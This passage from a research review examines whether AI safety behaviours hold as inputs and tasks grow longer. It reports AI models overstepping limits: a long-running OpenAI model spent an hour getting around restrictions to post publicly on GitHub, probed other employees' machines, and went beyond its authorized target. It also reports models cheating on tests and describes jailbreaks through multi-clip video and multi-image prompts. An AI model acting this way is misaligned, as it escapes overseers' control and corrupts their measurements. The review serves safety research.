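Adding images or video also gives a model more visual input, but few studies have tested whether the amount affects refusals. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined harmful questions with videos made of two-second clips, each showing a different scene related to the question. Across eight open models, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 57 percent with one clip to 65 percent with four.

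Length doesn't seem to be the main reason. In another version of the test, with the question written into the video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate rose from 69 percent with one clip to 80 percent with four different ones. When the researchers repeated a single clip two to four times, the rate stayed between 62 and 65 percent. When they gave the model still frames instead of a video, the rate was 50 to 52 percent, with no consistent difference between 8, 16, 24 and 32 frames.

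Varied clips may make harm harder to recognize, but each new clip also showed another aspect of the harmful subject, which might have helped the model write a fuller answer. Kang and colleagues didn't measure how well the models handled harmless questions about the same videos, so their results can't show whether safety fell faster than competence. Their longest videos lasted only ten seconds.

As a defense, the team had each of four models judge one randomly chosen frame before it saw the video. This reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 67 to 17 percent. When asked directly, the models could usually detect a problem from a single frame, yet they often answered when they received the whole video.

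Pairing a harmful video with a harmless question can produce a similar gap. *V-DEAL* (2026) found that such videos partly activated the internal signals associated with refusal, but often too weakly to make the model refuse. The study compared different kinds of input, rather than inputs of different lengths.

In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on harmful requests that a model could understand only by connecting two to four pictures. Attack success ranged from 15 percent for GPT-5.1 to 88 percent for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model. Among the open models, those better at connecting images often gave more harmful answers, partly because weaker models misunderstood the requests. Nearly half of the safe responses from LLaVA 1.5 7B were misunderstandings. GPT-5.1 combined strong reasoning with the lowest attack success rate,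 so greater ability doesn't have to make a model less safe. The researchers didn't report how attack success changed as they added pictures.

Long videos add another difficulty because many models process only a sample of the frames. If a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames, they are 30 seconds apart in an eight-minute video and nearly four minutes apart in a one-hour video, so a much longer harmful scene can fall between frames in the longer video. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this problem and leaves the safety of long-video models to future work. A model can't refuse because of harmful frames it never receives, but it would miss a harmless event of the same length just as easily.

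## Do safety behaviors hold over longer tasks?

An agent that works alone for hours may have received its instructions thousands of actions ago. It also meets obstacles that rarely come up in a short exchange, such as a blocked connection, and has to decide how to handle them without asking anyone. Hadeliya and colleagues padded an agent's prompt with filler, which lengthens the context but not the task. Researchers have measured how competence changes with task length, but there is much less evidence about how safety changes.

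### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon isn't a measure of how long an agent runs. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

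*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a safety test as long as this year's longest tasks would cover only a tenth of next year's range.

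The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. Most of the human completion times in the November update are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

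Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety test that covers only tasks of 3 to 30 minutes might show no decline in safety behaviors because the tasks hardly got harder.

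On very long tasks, it is difficult to measure competence separately from rule-keeping. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWEEK, 2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, according to Research & Development World.

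Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. A developer who counts every passed check as a success will therefore overestimate how well competence holds up on long tasks. The same figure for shorter tasks would show whether cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer.

### OpenAI's long-running model

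OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, it broke the limits set for it in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

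In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to make a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent about an hour working around restrictions that should have prevented the submission. Earlier models had given up on submitting.

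In other incidents, each action looked acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Safeguards that check one action at a time can miss such sequences. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations and made long runs easier for users to inspect.

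OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so it also trained the new model to remember them. After this training, the model stayed aligned for longer.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the network for no good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always try the same thing again. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

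OpenAI doesn't report how often runs went wrong, how long those runs were, when the problems appeared, or how much longer the model stayed aligned after the extra training. The account is good evidence that such failures happen and that evaluations designed for shorter runs can miss them. But it can't show that safety declined faster than competence, or even that the model became less careful as a run went on.

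### Chances, memory and persistence

Safety behaviors could fail on longer tasks for at least three reasons. A longer task has more steps and so more chances for failure, even if the risk at each step stays the same. The model may lose track of instructions it received early in the task. It may also persist after an obstacle that would have stopped a weaker model, and so get into situations where it can do more damage.

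Persistence is a capability, and it gives a model more chances to break a rule. Earlier OpenAI models looked safe partly because they stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. Suppose each attempt to get past an obstacle carries a 2 percent chance that the model breaks a rule. A model that gives up after one attempt will break a rule in 2 percent of blocked tasks, while an equally careful model that makes 20 attempts will do so in 33 percent.

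OpenAI's training helped, which suggests that forgotten instructions caused some of the failures, but they can't explain all of them. In one incident, the model said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around a security check, so it hadn't forgotten the check. The GitHub submission is ambiguous, because the model may have forgotten the instruction to use only Slack or may have prioritized the benchmark's instructions.

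A violation can also come from a misunderstanding. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. If such an instruction sets a limit, misreading it could look like disobedience.

An experiment could separate the causes by placing the same obstacle early in some runs and late in others. In half of each group, researchers would repeat the original instructions just before the obstacle. If the model is losing track of its instructions, it should break rules more often at the late obstacle, and the reminder should undo most of the increase. If longer runs only give the model more chances to fail, the violation rate at the obstacle should be the same early and late, with or without the reminder.

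Persistence would also produce similar violation rates early and late in a task. To detect it, researchers could limit how often the agent may retry after hitting a restriction. The limit should prevent most violations caused by persistence, but few of the failures scattered across ordinary steps. Researchers would also need to record whether the agent completed its task legitimately.

OpenAI has since tested something close to persistence, using an evaluation that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Since Astra can also complete week-long tasks, a model can evidently become more capable without breaking more rules of this kind.

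But this evaluation gives a single rate for each model, so it doesn't show whether violations become more common as tasks get longer. OpenAI also based it on a known incident, and a model may do worse in situations nobody has thought to test. Even a rate of zero leaves some doubt. If the test had 100 independent trials, a model with a true violation rate of 3 percent would still get a perfect score about one time in 20.

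### Agents under pressure to change goals

Experiments on goal drift test whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal it received at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each three-month step, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. It also received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch.

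The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, the drift score was 0.2. A score of 1 would mean the agent had completely abandoned its goal.

All four models drifted over 30 steps when the prompt only stated the goal. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other one.

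Some of this drift may come from safety training. Arike and colleagues found that messages caused the most drift when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. With profit as the goal, the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, and the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that moves money out of polluting companies after such an appeal is disobeying its instructions, but it may be acting on values its developers wanted it to have.

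In a harder test, the agent pursued profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and then had to return on its own to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more the models drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

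Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and the agents drifted much less in almost every case. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. The agents drifted more as the number of these replies increased. Agents may therefore drift mainly because they continue the pattern of their own earlier behavior, much as models copy the examples in a many-shot prompt. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

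If they are right, an agent may still be able to state an instruction it no longer follows, as the models in DriftBench did. The experiment that places an obstacle late in a run could also test this. If the agent still broke more rules at the late obstacle after a reminder, the record of its own earlier actions would be a likely cause.

Newer models do better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with profit as the goal. All the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But Arike and colleagues had warned that the simulation was too simple to compare future models, so this result is weak evidence about tasks that take days.

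Menon and colleagues also had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a version where GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps.

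The other models in that version usually recognized the right goal. They put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, because the instructions said to use the entire budget. It could also be a lack of competence, since an agent may understand its goal but fail to work out everything it requires. Unclear instructions also played a part. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini often fell short of the goal until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

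Having a record of their own earlier work in the context also affected some models. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after the same agent had worked for 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched to the new one. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

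The takeover results matter whenever one agent continues another's work. They also suggest that an early lapse can make later ones more likely within a single run, as it may in a conversation. But these experiments used only ten runs per condition, and taking over a drifting run had a quite different effect in a second simulation, which involved prioritizing emergency room patients. The goals also came from a prompt rather than from training, as did the rules in Gamage's experiment.

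### Erratic and systematic failures

An agent that fails on a long task may make the same mistake every time, or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason longer and take more actions. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

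error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

For coding tasks, the team used squared error, so an agent that fails a given test with probability q has an error of q and a variance of q(1 − q) on that test. An agent that fails half of all its attempts has an incoherence of 0 if it always fails the same half of the tests, and 0.5 if it fails each test half the time.

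In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its incoherence would be roughly 0.17, which would mean that most of its failures at that length were systematic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. When Sonnet 4 repeatedly answered the same question about disconnection, nearly every answer was different.

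Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To test this, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison doesn't show that extra length causes incoherence, since a model that has become confused may also take longer to finish.

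More capable models weren't consistently less erratic. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall and were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate, one step at a time, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

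In that experiment, the goal held up better than the ability to carry it out, the reverse of what Soares predicts. But the researchers trained the networks on exactly the goal they wanted, and developers of real agents can't count on being able to do that. If training rewards an agent for passing a check, the agent may learn to cheat consistently. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the training objective could come to dominate as models improve.

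They conclude that failures on complex tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a purposeful failure can also have a high incoherence score. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of its attempts, its incoherence on that rule is 0.99 by the squared-error measure, even if it carefully planned every violation. OpenAI's model kept working on the GitHub submission for an hour, which looks purposeful, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the model would do the same if it started over.

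Combining several attempts can reduce erratic failures. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent can't combine several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as publishing a file.

The two kinds of failure also need different tests. To find an erratic failure, a tester may have to repeat the same run many times, which takes a lot of time and compute if each run lasts days. A systematic failure should appear in most runs, but only if the test includes the situation that triggers it.

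## Does the gap close when training covers the longer range?

Developers can extend only capability training to longer material, extend safety training too, or keep safety training on short material and try to make its lessons generalize. If safety falls behind capability because safety training doesn't cover longer material, extending only capability training should widen the gap, and extending both should close it, at least up to the new length. The rival explanations differ mainly in their predictions beyond that length.

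### Longer reasoning without safety training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models, which had been pretrained but not trained as assistants, on about 20,000 solved mathematics problems. In the long version of the data, a teacher model first explored each problem by trying ideas, checking them and backtracking, then gave a clean step-by-step answer. The short version kept only the clean answer. The problems and final solutions were identical, so any difference in the results should come from the exploration.

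These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Measure | Before training | After short solutions | After long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 40.3% | 55.1% |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning | 61.8% | 69.1% | 74.4% |
| Attack success rate | 20.0% | 23.3% | 53.7% |
| Responses that justify answering | 6.3% | 31.0% | 67.3% |

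After training on the long solutions, the share of harmful requests that failed fell from 80 to 46.3 percent, a safety retention of 0.58, while every capability in the table improved. After training on the short solutions, safety retention was 0.96. These ratios compare a model before and after training, not at two lengths. Attack success also rose substantially in the other two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base.

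General writing ability can't explain most of the difference in attack success rates. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the response fully carried out the request, so a model could have scored as less safe just because it had learned to write fuller answers. But the attack success rate barely rose for the model trained on short solutions, even though a reward model rated its answers to ordinary open-ended requests higher than those of the model trained on long solutions.

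Before training, the model often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long solutions, it tended to give a warning, reason that the answer could serve an educational purpose, and then provide it. Across checkpoints of the long training, the rate of these justifications rose and fell with attack success (a correlation of 0.98). But the model trained on short solutions justified itself in 31 percent of responses with little loss of safety, so a justification alone doesn't lead to a harmful answer. Ren and colleagues detected justifications by matching phrases, which may count longer responses more often because they contain more text.

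They suggest that the long solutions strengthened a habit of persisting through obstacles, and that when a request is harmful, refusal becomes one more obstacle to get past. OpenAI's long-running model, which spent an hour working around restrictions, may have had a similar habit. At least one safety behavior improved, however. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 80 to 98 percent after the long solutions. Honesty of this kind may depend more on knowledge and careful reasoning than refusing does.

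The timing of a test also matters. At step 20 of 640 in the long training, the programming score had dropped from 37.5 to 14.8 percent, but it later rose to 55.1 percent. Safety did not recover in the same way, since attack success finished at 53.7 percent, above its average of 44.8 percent over the checkpoints. A developer who tested only at step 20 would have seen the lower programming score and might have missed the difference between capability and safety that remained at the end.

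A lack of coverage would explain this result, since the long training included mathematics but no refusals. The result also fits the view that competence rests on general methods. In another run, training the same model on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised its score on competition mathematics from 14.7 to 41.7 percent and on programming from 37.5 to 43.8 percent. The game teaches almost no mathematics, so the model must have learned something more general, such as how to search and check its work.

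To separate the two explanations, researchers could add harmful requests whose long reasoning ends in a refusal to the training data, then test with even longer reasoning. They might not need many examples. Training on 2,500 long solutions eight times each led to a competition mathematics score of 61.7 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for training on 20,000 solutions once each, using the same number of training steps. It is unknown whether repetition works as well for refusals. This experiment also can't show how long reasoning affects refusals learned in post-training, because these models had not been through that stage.

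### An agent trained on longer histories

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test of coverage with a small experiment in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents, which were small networks rather than language models, to search a simulated grid for a hidden goal while avoiding hidden hazards. Each agent made repeated attempts, called episodes, of up to 30 steps. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could improve only from the record of its earlier moves, rewards and costs.

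Every agent had a cost budget for each episode. A separate part of the network, the cost critic, estimated how much future cost each possible action would lead to. If π(a) is the probability that the agent would normally choose action a, Q(a) is the predicted cost and B is the remaining budget, the action's new weight is

π(a) × exp(−max(Q(a) − B, 0))

An action whose predicted cost fits within the budget keeps its full weight. If the remaining budget is 3 and the predicted cost is 5, the weight falls to about 14 percent of its original value. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Return measures success at reaching the goal, and a higher cost means more contact with hazards. In the main tests on this grid, the complete method achieved an average return of 0.90 and a cost of 0.87, compared with 0.62 and 1.66 for the method it built on.

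Kwon and colleagues trained one agent on histories of 300 steps, or about 10 episodes, and another on 1,500 steps, or about 50. They then gave both agents 50 episodes and up to 1,500 steps of history:

| Trained on | Return, episode 10 | Return, episode 50 | Cost, episode 10 | Cost, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 0.532 | 1.148 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 0.980 | 2.384 | 0.617 |

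At episode 10, the agent trained on 300 steps was more successful and safer than the other agent. By episode 50, its return had fallen by more than a third and its cost had quadrupled, while the other agent had improved on both measures. Anyone who stopped testing at the end of the shorter training range would have chosen the wrong agent.

Both success and safety therefore depended on coverage. It is less clear which declined faster, because the answer depends on the scale, as it did with high refusal rates. The comparison here assumes that the highest possible return is 1 and that each step on a hazard adds 1 to the cost. Over a full 30-step episode, the share of hazard-free steps then fell from 96 to 84 percent, keeping 88 percent of its original value, while return kept only 64 percent. By this measure, return declined faster. Measured by failures, safety declined faster, since cost rose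 by a factor of 4.1 and the shortfall in return by a factor of 2.8.

The agent may also have followed its rules despite the higher cost. The main tests on this grid used cost budgets of 1 to 15 per episode. If the test of history length used the same range, an average cost of 4.7 would have been within many of those budgets.

The explicit cost check did not prevent the decline, possibly because the policy and the critic share the network component that encodes the history. If that component handles long histories badly, both the choice of action and the estimate of its cost will be worse. Better training coverage of long histories would then improve both, as it did here.

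Language models may behave differently because they get less feedback about safety. These agents receive a cost in their history whenever they hit a hazard, just as they receive a reward when they reach the goal. A shared decline in these agents is therefore weak evidence of what happens when feedback about safety is missing.

### Training on whole conversations

For language models, the best evidence that safety training on longer conversations helps comes from conversations about images. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned existing single-turn requests into conversations of 1 to 10 turns. Some were harmless, some had a hidden aim, and others were open attacks. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, first on about 13,000 example conversations and then with reinforcement learning on 2,000 more.

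During reinforcement learning, a second model acted as a tutor. It scored each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and then adapted the next attack to what the model had just written. The reward for the whole conversation was

R = λ × lowest turn score + (1 − λ) × average turn score

where λ is between 0 and 1. If nine replies score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, which hides a serious failure. With λ at 0.5, the reward drops to 0.45. The model therefore has a strong incentive to avoid even one bad reply.

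Hu and colleagues also trained the 3B model on single-turn material, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of training. All the scores below come from conversations with several turns:

| Training | Passed for safety | Passed for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Single-turn fine-tuning | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| Single-turn fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 32.4% |
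| Multi-turn fine-tuning | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Multi-turn fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 70.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model when it trained on conversations but made it worse when it trained on single turns. The adaptive attacks were useful but not essential, since the model still scored 51.1 percent on safety without them. Skipping the fine-tuning stage did much more harm, leaving the score at 24.5 percent. The multi-turn examples may also have had an advantage because each one contains more replies to learn from, such as six in a six-turn conversation.

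The safety pass rates measure more than whether a model avoided harm. On the judge's scale from −3 to 3, a bare refusal scores 0 and a correct refusal with a lecture scores 2, but a conversation needed an average of at least 2.8 to pass on safety, so a model could fail just by being curt. The helpfulness score isn't an independent measure of competence either, because the judge's instructions treat refusing a harmful request as the helpful response. Comparing retention on the two scores would partly compare refusals with refusals.

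Other measures confirm that the model gave fewer harmful answers. When Hu and colleagues counted only replies with negative scores (at least mildly harmful ones) as failures, the estimated share of conversations that lasted ten turns without a failure rose from 9 to 80 percent. Assuming equal risk at every turn, that means the risk per turn fell from about 21 percent to about 2 percent. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched human ratings 89 percent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (91 percent).

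The benefit was smaller in longer conversations on SafeMT, a benchmark that another team built. These are the attack success rates for the 3B model:

| Turns in the conversation | Original model | After SaFeR-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% |

The training cut attack success by 76 percent in two-turn conversations but by 38 percent in eight-turn conversations. Safety retention from two turns to eight was 0.84 for the trained model and 0.89 for the original. The trained model was safer at every length, but it lost a larger share of its safety as conversations grew than the original did, even though all the lengths were within its training range.

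Longer conversations give the model more chances to fail, which could explain that loss. If SafeMT counts a harmful reply at any turn as a failure, and every two turns carried the same 6.15 percent risk, an eight-turn conversation would have a 22 percent chance of at least one harmful reply. The measured rate was slightly lower. The trained model's refusals therefore need not have weakened, but this calculation doesn't establish that they held steady, because the original model's rate did not follow the same pattern and longer conversations may contain different attacks.

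SaFeR-Steer therefore supports the first half of the coverage prediction, that safety training on longer conversations improves safety within the new range. It doesn't show that the gap between safety and capability closed, because that would require a separate test of competence at each length. The main tests stop at ten turns, where the training data ends, so they don't measure safety in longer conversations.

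### Short training with a longer reach

Some single-turn safety training carries over to conversations much better than other single-turn training. Hu and colleagues compared their method with several earlier ones on the 7B model:

| Training | Safety on single requests | Safety in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| TIS, single-turn | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| SPA-VL, single-turn | 77.1% | 37.3% |
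| SaFeR-VLM, single-turn | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| Multi-turn fine-tuning | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| Full SaFeR-Steer | 87.9% | 64.9% |

The columns use different pass rules, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid retention rate, but the models can be compared within each column. SaFeR-VLM, which trains a model to reason about safety, did worse than TIS and SPA-VL on single requests but far better in conversations. In conversations it also outscored the model fine-tuned on multi-turn examples. A developer choosing by single-turn score would have picked TIS over SaFeR-VLM.

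In the 3B model, by contrast, multi-turn fine-tuning reached 41.6 percent and SaFeR-VLM only 32.4. Perhaps a larger model can learn a more general lesson from the same short examples. Ren and colleagues saw something similar with capabilities, where long mathematics solutions brought broad gains to a 14B model but little or nothing to a 1.7B model. SaFeR-VLM differs from the other methods in both data and training technique, so the comparison can't establish that reasoning about safety caused the better transfer.

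Developers have also tried to teach general values during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. A model spec describes how a developer wants its models to behave. In Anthropic's 2026 work on model spec midtraining, single-turn training carried over to agent tasks. However, OpenAI had a negative result with alignment midtraining.

These results could differ for several reasons. Learning about a set of values might change what a model infers from later examples, so the benefit would depend on how well those examples fit the values. A long post-training stage might overwrite what the model learned in midtraining, or produce the same behavior without it. The choice of test also matters, because a model that already behaves well on a test has little room to improve on it. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same post-training to models with and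 without midtraining, and measuring both after each stage.

Successful transfer from single turns to agent tasks counts against a strict version of the coverage explanation, in which a behavior extends only as far as its training examples. It fits better with the idea that safety training can draw on something the model already understands. But agent tasks differ from chats in kind as well as length. A model that behaves well in a short agent task may still fail after hundreds of steps, and only a test that varies the number of steps would reveal this.

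### Past the newly covered range

Kwon and colleagues did run trained agents well beyond their training range, using two simulated robots called Point and Car. Training had covered histories of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. The robots then completed 100 episodes with no further training:

| Robot | Episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 20 | 0.642 | 1.736 |
| Point | 100 | 0.339 | 11.546 |
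| Car | 20 | 0.911 | 1.445 |
| Car | 50 | 0.039 | 0.203 |
| Car | 100 | 0.045 | 2.343 |

The Point agent's return fell by almost half, and its cost rose more than sixfold. The Car agent almost completely stopped succeeding. Its cost was also very low at episode 50, so it looked safe when it could barely do the task, like a language model too confused to carry out a harmful request. By episode 100, it was still failing, and its cost was higher than at episode 20.

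Safety didn't consistently fail before competence, which is some evidence against the prediction that safety will always fail first even when training covers both equally. But the two robots behaved so differently that they don't support the idea that safety and competence decline steadily together either. Because the robots again got feedback about costs, they are a poor guide to agents that can break a rule without noticing.

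The robots' performance also deteriorated even though their input never became longer than in training. At every step they received only the latest 1,500 steps of history, so older episodes dropped out. One possible reason for the decline is that the remaining history no longer contained their early exploration. Language-model services can similarly shorten a long conversation by removing or summarizing old messages. This keeps the prompt within the trained length, but the model may still face a situation that its training never included.

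None of the language-model studies discussed here has shown that a gap closed by training on a longer range stays closed well beyond that range. These studies include Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning against many-shot prompts and OpenAI's training of its long-running model to remember instructions.

SaFeR-Steer would suit such a test because its models are fairly small and its training range is known. Researchers could run the original and trained models on attacks of 10, 20 and 50 turns, and on harmless tasks of the same lengths. They would need to report the risk at each turn as well as the total, because even if the trained model's risk stayed at roughly 2 percent per turn, about two thirds of 50-turn attacks would produce at least one harmful reply.
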